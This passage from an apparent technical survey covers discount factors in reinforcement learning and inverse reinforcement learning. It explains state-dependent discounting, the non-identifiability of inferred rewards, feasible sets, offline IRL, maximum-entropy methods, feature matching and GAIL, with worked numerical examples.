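where $\Pi$ is the plan after action $a$. By dynamic consistency, the utility before the action and the expected utility after it rank all such plans in the same way. Expected-utility theory allows two scales that agree in this sense, including on random mixtures of plans, to differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. The constant is $R(s,a)$ and the multiplier is $\Gamma(s,a)$. Both may vary with the state and the action. An ordinary MDP with a fixed $\gamma$ satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms do not force $\Gamma$ to be constant.

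In an example from Pitis, a walker on one of three parallel cliff paths can jump down one level at a time but can't climb. Walking forever has a utility of 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. Suppose that from the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80 and walking one more step before jumping is worth 70. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for a step on the middle path must be −2, since $-2 + 0.9 \times 80 = 70$. Walking there forever would then be worth $-2/0.1 = -20$ instead of 0. A reward of 0 with $\Gamma = 0.875$ matches both the 70 and the 0. In the full example, fitting rewards at $\gamma = 0.9$ makes walking forever worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, which reverses the walker's preference between them.

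The multiplier can exceed 1 in some states, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier theorists ruled this out because repeating such a step forever could produce unlimited utility. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot make the same opening move forever, and that an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences.

For a designer who could compute the optimal policy, a fixed $\gamma$ would still suffice. Pitis proves that for any $\gamma$ below 1 there is exactly one reward function,

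$$R_\gamma(s,a) = U^{*}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^{*}(s')\big],$$

that reproduces the optimal utilities, where $U^{*}$ is the utility of continuing optimally. Constructing it requires already knowing $U^{*}$, and it may rank suboptimal policies wrongly, as the cliff example shows. An agent that can represent only suboptimal policies may therefore choose a worse one. In such tasks a discount that varies by state may be more faithful, for instance one that drops to zero where an episode truly ends.

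### A procedure for choosing and testing γ

A designer should first choose the measure for judging the finished agent, and keep it separate from the $\gamma$ used in training. This measure might be the total reward over 10,000 steps from a specified set of starting states. If the process has a 1% chance of ending after each step, the measure itself should include a discount of 0.99. Discounted returns computed with different values of $\gamma$ are not comparable, because their effective horizons differ.

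The longest delay that should affect a decision sets a lower limit on $\gamma$. If a later reward is $k$ times as large and arrives $d$ steps later, the agent waits for it only when $\gamma > k^{-1/d}$. For example, a delivery robot that should accept a 200-step delay for a reward 50% larger needs a $\gamma$ of at least 0.998. For an immediate loss of $c$ followed by a gain of $g$ on every later step, the limit is $c/(c+g)$. The designer should estimate delays and rates of gain in seconds or days, convert them to steps, and repeat the conversion whenever the length of a step changes.

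If a small model of the task is available, the designer can solve it exactly for many values of $\gamma$ and note where the optimal policy changes. A fine grid is better than two extreme values, because the optimal policy may change and then change back between them. Solving the model again with slightly different transition probabilities shows whether the optimal policy depends on details that can't be determined from the data.

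For the full task, spacing the candidates by effective horizon is better than spacing them by $\gamma$. Horizons of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.967, 0.99, 0.9967 and 0.999. The designer should give each candidate the same amount of data and several independent training runs, and score them all on the measure fixed at the beginning. If the largest discount factor scores best, the designer should try larger ones.

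If a candidate below the calculated limit performs best, the designer should find out why before adopting it. A good test is to repeat the comparison with several times as much data. If the best $\gamma$ rises, the shorter horizon was probably compensating for noise, and the designer will need to revise the choice as data accumulate. If it stays low, the agent may be unable to learn long-range values with its current network, or the evaluation may be too short to show the benefit of a higher $\gamma$.

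The length of the evaluation runs needs a separate check. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows how guessing this length can give misleading results. In a two-state process with a mixing time of 4, sampling the reward after two steps gave a biased estimate of the long-run average. Sampling after four steps did too, because the state frequencies were still only approximately right. Waiting 30 steps nearly removed the bias but used many more steps per sample. Estimating the mixing time directly is resource-intensive, and the estimate covers only one policy. A practical alternative is to start each policy from several different states and double the run length until the ranking of the candidates stops changing. Agreement between the starting states is reassuring, but all the runs may still have missed some region of the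 state space.

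## Why Bellman optimality gives no direct objective for inferring rewards

When the reward is known, Bellman optimality is a definite target because the reward determines the operator $T$ and its single fixed point. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the reward is unknown, so $T$ is too, and an observer can choose a reward that makes almost any value function the fixed point.

### A reward for every table of values

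Take any table of state-action values $Q$ and define the reward as

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Moving the sum to the other side gives the Bellman optimality equation, so $Q$ is the optimal table for this reward. The equation leaves only one possible $r$ for each $Q$, so for given transition probabilities and a given $\gamma < 1$, rewards and optimal tables match one to one. *IQ-Learn* (2021) proves a similar result for a fixed policy with an entropy bonus and builds a learning algorithm on it.

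Pitis used the same formula to construct a reward from optimal utilities. That reward is unique because Pitis started from complete preferences, which determine every entry of the table. But someone who watches an expert act learns only which action has the highest entry in each state.

The $s_0$/$x$ example, in which L ends the process, R leads to $x$, and $\gamma = 0.9$, shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the expert chooses R and then "bad", which was the worst of the four policies under the original rewards. The observer can make this policy optimal by writing down a table in which R has the highest entry at $s_0$ and "bad" has the highest entry at $x$, and then applying the formula.

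| | L | R | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice of $Q$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resulting reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second choice of $Q$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Resulting reward | 0 | −3.5 | 4 | 5 |

Under the first reward, R itself gives the expert a small positive reward. Under the second, R gives a large negative reward, which the expert accepts in order to reach $x$. Both rewards explain the behaviour perfectly, but they lead to different predictions. If R starts to fail half the time, ending the process without reaching $x$, it is worth $0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55$ under the first reward and $-3.5 + 2.25 = -1.25$ under the second. L is still worth 0, so the expert would keep choosing R under the first reward and switch to L under the second.

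An observer who adjusts $r$ and $Q$ together to reduce the Bellman error will therefore always reach zero. For any choice of one, some choice of the other gives zero error. The Bellman error does not include the expert's actions. They matter only if the observer also requires the expert's action to have the highest entry of $Q$ in each state, and the formula can meet that requirement for any policy.

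### Ng and Russell's inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards make a fully known policy optimal. In the simplest case, the expert's policy is deterministic and the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so the expert's action is best if its next states have the highest average value.

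Those values are linear in the reward, by the matrix formula $V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ from the first section. Let $P_a(s)$ be the row of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. The expert's policy is optimal in every state exactly when

$$\big(P_{\pi(s)}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Everything here except $R$ is known, so Bellman optimality reduces to linear inequalities in $R$, one for each state and each action the expert rejects. The maximum that made the forward problem nonlinear disappears because the observer already knows which action attains it.

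For the machine that can be working ($W$) or broken ($B$), suppose the expert runs it gently and repairs it after a breakdown. Both inequalities reduce to

$$R(W) \ge R(B).$$

The behaviour shows that the expert does not prefer a broken machine, and nothing more. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy the condition, and so do 100 and −3, or 5 and 5. The last pair is constant and makes every policy optimal. Constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities, because each row of probabilities adds up to 1 and the difference between two rows cancels any constant. (In a task that ends, the constant has to continue after the end. A reward of 1 for each action in the $s_0$/$x$ example makes R better than L, since R prolongs the episode.)

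If an expert runs the machine hard and repairs it, only constant rewards make the expert optimal. Running hard is optimal only if the broken state is worth at least as much as the working one, and repairing is optimal only if the reverse is true, so the two states must have equal value. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes a class of problems in which no non-zero reward makes the expert optimal. Strictly, that class is empty, because a non-zero constant reward makes any expert optimal, but the observer learns little more from finding that only constant rewards fit this expert.

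The difficulty disappears if rewards may depend on the action. A reward of 1 for running hard and for repairing, and 0 for the other two actions, makes this expert optimal. Restricting rewards to states therefore lets the inequalities rule out some explanations. But the restriction may be false, as it was in the original machine example, where the reward depended on the action.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, remark that the expert's actions are optimal under any rewards that are positive for those actions and zero for all others. This is not always true. Suppose an expert in the $s_0$/$x$ example chooses L and "good". Rewards of 0.1 for L and 10 for "good" would make R worth 9, so L would no longer be optimal. The remark does hold when all the expert's actions get the same positive reward.

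To select one reward from the many that qualify, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own. Their linear programme looks for a reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, added up over states. It subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards and caps the size of each. With a cap of 1, the programme for the gentle expert maximises

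$$1.25\,\big[R(W) - R(B)\big] - \lambda\,\big[\,|R(W)| + |R(B)|\,\big].$$

The inferred rewards are 1 and −1 for $\lambda$ below 1.25, and both are zero for $\lambda$ above 1.25. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the penalty alone determines whether the rewards show a clear preference or none.

Komanduru and Honorio instead require each left-hand side to be at least 1, which rules out constant rewards, and minimise the total size of the reward. For the gentle expert this gives $R(W) - R(B) = 4$, but setting $(R(W), R(B))$ to $(4, 0)$, $(2, -2)$ or $(0, -4)$ gives the same total size. When the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, their method guarantees that, with enough samples, the recovered reward also makes the expert Bellman-optimal under the true probabilities. The number of samples they require grows as $1/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest margin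 that a reward of total size 1 can give the expert in every state.

### The feasible set

Another approach is to describe all the rewards that fit and postpone the choice among them. Researchers call these rewards the feasible set. For rewards that depend on the action, *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) characterises the optimal tables of such rewards. Inserting them into the inverse formula gives

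$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)V(s') - A(s,a).$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state, and it shifts reward between the present and the future. $A(s,a)$ measures how much worse an action is than the expert's. It is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the corresponding result for tasks of fixed length.

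With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. A deterministic expert leaves 100 values of $V$ free and restricts only the sign of 300 values of $A$. Bellman optimality therefore excludes many rewards but doesn't determine any of the 400 numbers.

The same set has a geometric description if the observer requires only J-optimality. By the occupancy formula, a reward is feasible when

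$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big[d^{\pi_E}(s,a) - d(s,a)\big] \ge 0$$

for the occupancy $d$ of every policy, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses this description, and requires rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 so that their scale is fixed. This excludes the zero reward. In a process that never ends, it still admits the reward that is the same for every state and action.

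### How far "not well defined" is right

Jarboui and Perchet call Bellman optimality "not well defined for the inverse problem", and they are right in two senses. First, the fixed point of $T$ is a specific function only once the reward is given. Second, the criterion only tests whether a reward makes the expert optimal in every state, so it gives an algorithm no way to rank the rewards that pass.

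Bellman optimality can be applied to inverse problems, so the phrase is too strong if it means otherwise. For a known policy and known transitions, the inequalities give a precise condition that a computer can check. Ng and Russell had published an IRL framework that solves the problem under this criterion 21 years before Jarboui and Perchet stated that none did. Komanduru and Honorio judged their own method by whether the expert was Bellman-optimal under the reward it returned. Jarboui and Perchet's statement does fit the methods they set out to improve, which compare the expert's discounted visits with those of a learned policy.

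Expected return does not remove the ambiguity either, since constant rewards in a continuing process pass its test too. What return does provide is a single number for each reward, the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible return:

$$J^{*}(r) - J(\pi_E; r).$$

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) uses this shortfall to grade rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions that both end the process. If a reward function assigns 0.99 to the chosen action and 1 to the other, the shortfall is 0.01. If it assigns 0 to the chosen action instead, the shortfall is 1. Neither reward function is feasible, but the first is nearly compatible with the expert's behaviour. A related framework, *Reward Compatibility* (2025), also defines a feasible set for an imperfect expert, whose shortfall under the true reward lies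 between two known limits.

Minimising the shortfall is not enough to determine the reward, because the shortfall is zero for every feasible reward, including the zero reward. Halving any reward also halves its shortfall, so an algorithm could minimise the shortfall by shrinking the reward to zero. The designer therefore has to fix the reward's scale or add a further preference among rewards.

A designer can build a similar number for Bellman optimality. Let $g_r(s)$ be the expert's shortfall in state $s$ under the reward $r$, and give every state a positive weight $c(s)$. The sum

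$$\sum_s c(s)\,g_r(s)$$

is zero exactly when the expert is Bellman-optimal under $r$. If the weights add up to 1, the sum is also the return shortfall of an expert whose start-state distribution is $c$. A loss for Bellman optimality therefore exists, but it is a return loss in which the expert may begin anywhere. Using it requires knowledge of what the expert would do from every state.

### States the expert never visits

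Recorded trajectories rarely reveal the expert's full policy. An expert who always starts in $s_0$ and chooses L never enters $x$, so the observer cannot tell whether the full policy is "L and good" or "L and bad". Bellman optimality requires $r(x,\text{good}) \ge r(x,\text{bad})$ for the first policy and $r(x,\text{good}) \le r(x,\text{bad})$ for the second. A reward that satisfies the criterion under both policies must therefore give the two actions equal reward in $x$, simply because the data are missing.

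In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) redefined the feasible set for offline IRL, where the observer has a set of recordings and cannot ask the expert for more. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues' 2021 definition required the expert's action to be optimal in every state under any reward in the set. The new definition requires only that the expert earn the highest possible return from the start.

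In the example, the new definition requires

$$r(s_0,\text{L}) \ge r(s_0,\text{R}) + 0.9\,\max\{r(x,\text{good}),\, r(x,\text{bad})\}.$$

The observer can check this without knowing what the expert would do in $x$. The new set consists of every reward in the old set for either "L and good" or "L and bad". In general, it is the union of the old sets for all policies that agree with the expert in the states the expert visits. The old and new sets are the same when the expert visits every state.

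Lazzati and colleagues argue that optimality in unvisited states is unnecessary if the observer wants to use the reward to train an agent that begins from the same start. This has the same limit as in the forward problem. A reward that gives 1 for L, 0.5 for "bad" and 0 for everything else belongs to the new set, and an agent trained on it will choose "bad" if someone places it in $x$. The recordings don't show whether the expert would approve.

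Even the new definition requires information that recordings of the expert may lack. To know that L beats R, the observer must know where R leads, but this expert never takes R. Recordings of someone who explores more widely may fill some of the gaps. Where gaps remain, Lazzati and colleagues compute a smaller set of rewards that are feasible under every transition model consistent with the data, and a larger set of rewards that are feasible under at least one.

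Suppose the observer knows that both actions in $x$ end the process but does not know where R leads, and consider rewards that assign 1 to L and 0 to "bad".

| Reward for R | Reward for "good" | Feasible if R leads to $x$? | Feasible if R ends the process? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | In both sets |
| 0 | 2 | No | Yes | In the larger set only |
| 1.5 | 0 | No | No | In neither set |

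(The conclusions are the same whether or not R also leads back to $s_0$.) Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can narrow the gap between the two sets with any amount of the same kind of data.

The smaller set is never empty. As they point out, a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes the expert optimal under any transition probabilities, because no policy can earn more than 0. Such a reward is safe, but it does little more than penalize departures from the expert's actions, and it doesn't explain why the expert chose them.

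The two kinds of recording also require different amounts of data. A deterministic expert shows its action the first time it enters a state, so the observer only needs enough trajectories to see every state the expert visits. If the rarest of these occurs in 1% of trajectories, about 300 trajectories give a 95% chance of seeing it. Learning the transition probabilities to an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes repeated samples, and the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Lazzati and colleagues' more cautious algorithm, PIRLO, allows for the remaining statistical error by considering every transition model that the data do not rule out. With high probability, every reward in its smaller set makes the expert exactly optimal, but this guarantee requires more data.

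### Experts who choose at random

An expert who sometimes takes inferior actions reveals more than one who never does. Cao and colleagues study experts who maximise the expected discounted sum of reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of their choices, where entropy measures how random a choice is. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to Ng and Russell's penalty.) The best policy for such an expert takes every action with positive probability:

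$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

$Q$ and $V$ now include the entropy bonus. Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) - V(s) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can therefore compute the exact differences between the actions' values from how often the expert takes each action. With $\lambda = 1$, if the expert takes one action nine times as often as another, its value is higher by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

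Cao and colleagues prove that the reward nevertheless remains undetermined. For any policy $\pi$ with positive probabilities, any $\gamma$ below 1 and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

This is the formula for the feasible set with $A(s,a)$ replaced by $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The observed frequencies determine the first term, but $v$ is as unconstrained as $V$ was. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 values. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, and the remaining 100 are the unconstrained values of $v$.

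To see that $v$ really is the value function for this reward, let $V^{*}$ be the true one and $h(s) = (V^{*}(s) - v(s))/\lambda$. Substituting the reward into the Bellman equation with the entropy bonus gives

$$e^{h(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big).$$

In the state where $h$ is largest, the right-hand side is at most $e^{\gamma \max h}$. Hence $\max h \le \gamma \max h$, so $h$ cannot be positive anywhere. By the same reasoning in the state where $h$ is smallest, $h$ cannot be negative anywhere, so $V^{*} = v$.

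Suppose an expert in the $s_0$/$x$ example chooses L 80% of the time and R 20%, and in $x$ chooses "good" and "bad" equally often. Let $\lambda = 1$, and set $v$ to zero in $s_0$ and after the process ends. Three choices of $v(x)$ give three rewards that fit this behaviour exactly. The last column shows how often the expert would choose R under each reward if R began to fail half the time, ending the process without reaching $x$.

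| $v(x)$ | Reward for L | Reward for R | Reward for "good" and for "bad" | Predicted frequency of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.22 | −3.41 | 1.31 | 9% |
| −2 | −0.22 | 0.19 | −2.69 | 38% |

With $v(x) = 2$, the expert dislikes R but values reaching $x$, so R loses most of its appeal when it becomes less reliable. With $v(x) = -2$, the expert enjoys R and would rather avoid $x$, so the failures make R more attractive. More recordings of the original task can't distinguish these explanations, because all three give the same probabilities for every action. Cao and colleagues stress that the reason to want the true reward is prediction in a changed environment. An observer who only wants to imitate the expert in the original task already has the policy and can use any of the three rewards.

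The terms in $v$ resemble reward shaping, a technique for speeding up learning. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Upsilon(s') - \Upsilon(s)$ to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$, for any function $\Upsilon$, leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are. The predictions in the table still differ because each reward depends only on the state and action, and includes an average over next states under the old transition probabilities. If the terms in $v$ depended on the next state actually reached, all three rewards would predict 20%. That agreement would not be evidence that 20% is correct, because the expert's true reward might be the one in any row of the table.

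More recordings of the same kind cannot determine $v$. However, Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors determines that reward up to an added constant.

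## Fitting a reward by matching discounted state visits

Most IRL methods fit a reward by minimising the expert's shortfall in start-state return. They look for the reward under which the best policy beats the expert by the smallest amount:

$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi; r) - J(\pi_E; r)\big].$$

Renard and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a policy $\pi$ with a high return, and the other chooses a reward $r$ that makes the expert's policy $\pi_E$ look as good as possible. If no available reward makes the expert optimal, the game still has a solution, the reward that comes closest.

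Because the return is reward times occupancy, the difference in brackets equals

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big[d^{\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big].$$

The observer needs to know only the expert's discounted visits, which it can get from recordings. Suppose the learner must commit to a policy first, and the reward player can then choose any reward. The reward player can make the reward arbitrarily negative at state-action pairs the learner visits more often than the expert does, and arbitrarily large at pairs the learner visits less often. Under this formula, the learner avoids an unlimited loss only by matching the expert's discounted occupancy exactly. The order of play doesn't change the value of the game, because the objective is linear in both reward and occupancy and the set of possible occupancies is convex.

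Here the expert from the $s_0$/$x$ example chooses L 80% of the time and splits evenly between "good" and "bad", and $\gamma = 0.9$. The learner starts by choosing each action half the time.

| Discounted visits | L | R | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Expert minus learner | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.135 | −0.135 |

Gradient descent moves the reward in the direction given by the last row. The reward for L rises and the other three rewards fall, so a learner that adapts to the new reward chooses L more often. The reward stops changing when the two rows of visits agree.

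### Matching features

A large MDP has too many states to estimate a separate occupancy for each one, so Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the problem to estimating a few numbers. They were thinking of tasks such as motorway driving, which people do well without being able to say how much weight they give to speed, distance and lane. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and might indicate a collision or driving in the middle lane. The weights $w$ are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.

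The feature expectations of a policy are its discounted feature totals,

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\phi(s),$$

so its return is $w \cdot F(\pi)$. Whatever the true weights are,

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_E)| = |w \cdot (F(\pi) - F(\pi_E))| \le \|F(\pi) - F(\pi_E)\|_2 .$$

Therefore, if a learner's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its return under the expert's reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return. The observer does not need to know that reward.

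Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, it stops. Otherwise, it computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. No single policy on the final list may match the expert, so the learner draws one at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The probabilities can be set so that the average features match the expert's to within $\varepsilon$.

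Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds depends on the number of features $k$, on $\gamma$ and on $\varepsilon$, but not on the number of states. The same holds for the number of expert trajectories that suffices for success with probability $1-\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, an allowed loss of 5 out of a possible return of 100, and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound comes to about 400,000 trajectories. It is useful more because it doesn't depend on the number of states than for the figure itself. The experiments used grids of 16,384 cells divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region. A simpler variant, which replaces the margin calculation with a geometric projection, approached the expert's features slightly faster.

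A learner's return can be close to the expert's even when its behaviour is seriously different. Suppose the expert's discounted total of collisions is 0.1 and the learner's is 0.4. Even if the expert cares only about avoiding collisions, their returns differ by at most 0.3 out of 100, although the learner crashes four times as often.

The features also limit what the learner can copy. On the grid, a learner can match the time spent in each region and wander anywhere within it. This does no harm if the reward is the same throughout each region. If the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the features but not equal to one, Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference between the two. If no weighted sum is close to the true reward, the learner may match every feature and still do something the expert would never do.

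### Adding entropy

Matching features doesn't settle which reward to report, since the zero reward always minimises the shortfall. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues changed the model of the expert instead of adding a rule for choosing among rewards. They assign a probability to every sequence of decisions, and among all the distributions that match the expert's features they choose the one with the highest entropy, so that they assume nothing beyond the match. When each action has only one possible outcome, a sequence with a total reward higher by 1 is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely.

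When outcomes are random, an agent controls only its actions, so later versions use the causal entropy $H(\pi)$, the expected discounted sum of the entropies of the agent's choices. The problem becomes

$$\min_r\ \Big(\max_{\pi}\big[J(\pi; r) + H(\pi)\big]\Big) - J(\pi_E; r).$$

The zero reward no longer automatically minimizes the loss. Suppose the expert in the $s_0$/$x$ example always chooses L. Under the zero reward, the best policy is the most random one, and the loss equals its entropy, $\ln(1 + 2^{0.9}) \approx 1.05$. A reward of 5 for L and 0 for everything else lowers the loss to about 0.012. A reward of 10 for L lowers it further, but no finite reward brings it to zero, because a learner with an entropy bonus always keeps some chance of choosing R. If an expert never deviates, the inferred reward therefore grows without bound unless the observer caps it or adds a penalty.

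Entropy also makes the best policy for each reward unique, so the learner's visits are well defined at every step of the fit. Reward can still be shifted between the present and the future without changing that policy, as Cao and colleagues describe.

Early algorithms solved a complete reinforcement learning problem after every change of reward. Renard and colleagues instead alternate single updates of the policy and the reward, and they cap the feature weights. To estimate the learner's discounted features, they stop each simulated run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and add up the features without a discount. Their bound on the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for finding a reward under which the expert is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, apart from any error that arises because the features can't express a better reward. The bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for guaranteeing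 that the optimal policy for the recovered reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's policy. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second bound is 10,000 times the first if the constants are similar. An observer can therefore use much less simulation to explain the expert's return than to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

### Adversarial imitation

Many people who use IRL only want a policy that behaves like the expert and never look at the reward. Behavioural cloning learns such a policy directly, by training a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) points out that its errors compound, because a small mistake leads to a state slightly unlike those in the recordings, where the next mistake is more likely. IRL scores whole trajectories, so it penalises a policy that drifts away from the expert's states.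 But it learns the policy indirectly, through a reward, and can be slow.

Ho and Ermon worked out what policy comes from running IRL and then ordinary reinforcement learning on the result. Let $\psi(r)$ be a convex penalty on rewards. The final policy is the one that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathcal{D}_{\psi}\big(d^{\pi}, d^{\pi_E}\big) - H(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_\psi$ is a measure of mismatch between occupancies that the penalty determines. With no penalty, the policy matches the expert's occupancy exactly. If the penalty is infinite for every reward outside a class of weighted feature sums and zero inside it, the result is feature matching with an entropy bonus.

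In this formulation, the learner looks for the most random policy that visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does. This sets one constraint per pair, and the reward for a pair is the Lagrange multiplier of its constraint. The reward rises when the learner visits the pair too rarely and falls when the learner visits it too often.

Exact matching is a poor aim with real recordings. In a large MDP most state-action pairs never occur in the data, and an exact match would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that gives a smoother measure, and the resulting method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier alongside the policy. The classifier outputs $D(s,a)$, the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert and not from the learner. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives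 its objective as

$$\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big].$$

The learner then treats $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as its reward. If the expert visits a state-action pair three times as often as the learner, the best classifier outputs 0.75 there and the reward is 1.39. If the learner visits it three times as often as the expert, the output is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29.

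With the best possible classifier, the objective measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only when they are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several interacting agents, describes GAIL as minimising this divergence minus a multiple of the policy's entropy.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) argues that GAIL is not fully an IRL method because it doesn't recover a reward function. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the classifier's best output is 1/2 everywhere, so the formula for the learner's reward gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for every state-action pair. This constant reward contains no information about what the expert wanted, which makes GAIL's final classifier an unsuitable source of reward for training a new agent, perhaps in a changed environment.

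### Does discounting favour short-term mimicry?

Feature matching, GAIL and related methods compare discounted visits. Jarboui and Perchet object that this gives almost no weight to the distant future. A learner can score well by copying the expert's first steps, while one that takes a long time to settle scores badly even if it eventually behaves exactly as the expert does. They conclude that standard IRL has a built-in bias against policies with long mixing times.

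Later steps count so little that Abbeel and Ng cut each recording off once the remaining steps can contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the return. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an allowed error of 1 out of a maximum return of 100, the cutoff comes after about 458 steps, and nothing the expert does afterwards influences the fit.

Suppose an expert walks steadily forever. One learner copies it perfectly for 100 steps, then falls and stays on the ground. Another stumbles for 100 steps, then walks exactly like the expert forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the discounted weight, so the learner that falls spends 37% of its discounted visits in the wrong states, and the one that recovers spends 63%. An algorithm that matches discounted visits would rate the learner that falls as the closer match to the expert.

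Whether this is a fault depends on how the observer will judge the learner. The ranking is wrong if the learner has to walk all day, but right if the discount reflects a real chance of stopping after each step, because most runs will then end before the stumbling learner recovers. In that case, matching discounted visits keeps the learner's return close to the demonstrator's under every possible reward, as Abbeel and Ng's inequality shows.

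Jarboui and Perchet argue that the bias arises because the policy step maximises expected return, measured from the start, instead of aiming for Bellman optimality. This part of their explanation is doubtful, because a Bellman-optimal policy for a low $\gamma$ is also short-sighted, as the two-loop example showed. The preference for early steps comes from the discount factor, and the bias in matching comes from the weights that the observer puts on the visits.

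### Averaging over future states

Their remedy, introduced earlier, is to average a policy's action values over later points in the run, with probability $\eta(k)$ on the point $k$ steps after the start. The new criterion is

$$J^{\eta}(\pi) = \sum_{k} \eta(k)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_k,a_k)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k}\eta(k)\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_{t+k}\Big].$$

Putting all of $\eta$ on $k = 0$ gives back the ordinary return. In general, the reward at step $n$ enters once for every starting point $k \le n$, with a discount of $\gamma^{n-k}$, so its total weight is

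$$u(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \eta(k)\,\gamma^{\,n-k}.$$

For a geometric distribution with the same parameter, $\eta(k) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, every term in the sum is equal and

$$u(n) = (1-\gamma)\,(n+1)\,\gamma^n .$$

The factor $n+1$ makes the weight rise before it falls. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight peaks at steps 98 and 99, where it is 37 times the weight of step 0. Under ordinary discounting, step 99 has 0.37 times the weight of step 0. The weighted average step rises from 99 to 198. The first 100 steps have 27% of the weight, so the learner that falls misplaces 73% of its visits and the one that recovers misplaces 27%. This reverses their ranking. As the stretch over which $\eta$ is uniform grows, the criterion approaches the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, by the identity that Naik and colleagues use.

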